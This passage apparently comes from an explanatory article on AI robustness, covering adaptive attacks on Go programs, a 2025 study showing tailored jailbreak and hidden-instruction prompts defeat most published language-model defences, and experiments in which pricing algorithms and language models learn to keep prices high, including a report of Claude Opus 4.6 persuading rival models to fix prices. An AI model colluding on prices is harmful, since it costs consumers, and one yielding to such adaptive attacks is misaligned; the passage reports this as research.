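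Researchers then tried to fix the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. In the first, KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training, but a new adversary still won 91% of games. The second trained attackers and defenders in turn for several rounds, and a new adversary won 81%. The third used a different type of neural network, and a new adversary won 78%. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but most of the new attacks that succeeded were variations on the same loop.

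Defences for language models have had similar problems. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or follow hidden instructions. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

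These studies measure performance close to the worst case, because the attacker can practise against a fixed target without limit. A system may perform considerably better if the company running it limits how often people can query it, or changes it before attackers have finished studying it. The studies still show that a high average score, even a superhuman one, does not guarantee good performance against an opponent that adapts.

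### AI systems in the same market

Trivedi and colleagues base their point about pricing algorithms on a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which Q-learning algorithms set prices for simulated firms. The algorithms couldn't communicate, but they learned to keep prices high and earned most of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. If one cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

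Because Calvano and colleagues knew the rules of the market, they could calculate the best response to each algorithm's final strategy. The algorithms often played exactly that response, so their regret was zero given their rival's strategy. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn these strategies, in a market where costs and demand stayed the same. A real market would probably have changed long before they finished learning.

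Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer first checked that GPT-4 could find a profitable price without competitors. They then had two copies compete, and the copies soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, even when the instructions didn't mention collusion.

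More recent models have also agreed on prices openly. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that in a version of its vending test with several competing models, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to charge the same prices. This version ranks models by how much money they make, so it measures whether a model does better than the others in the simulation. A model's result can therefore change when its rivals are replaced.
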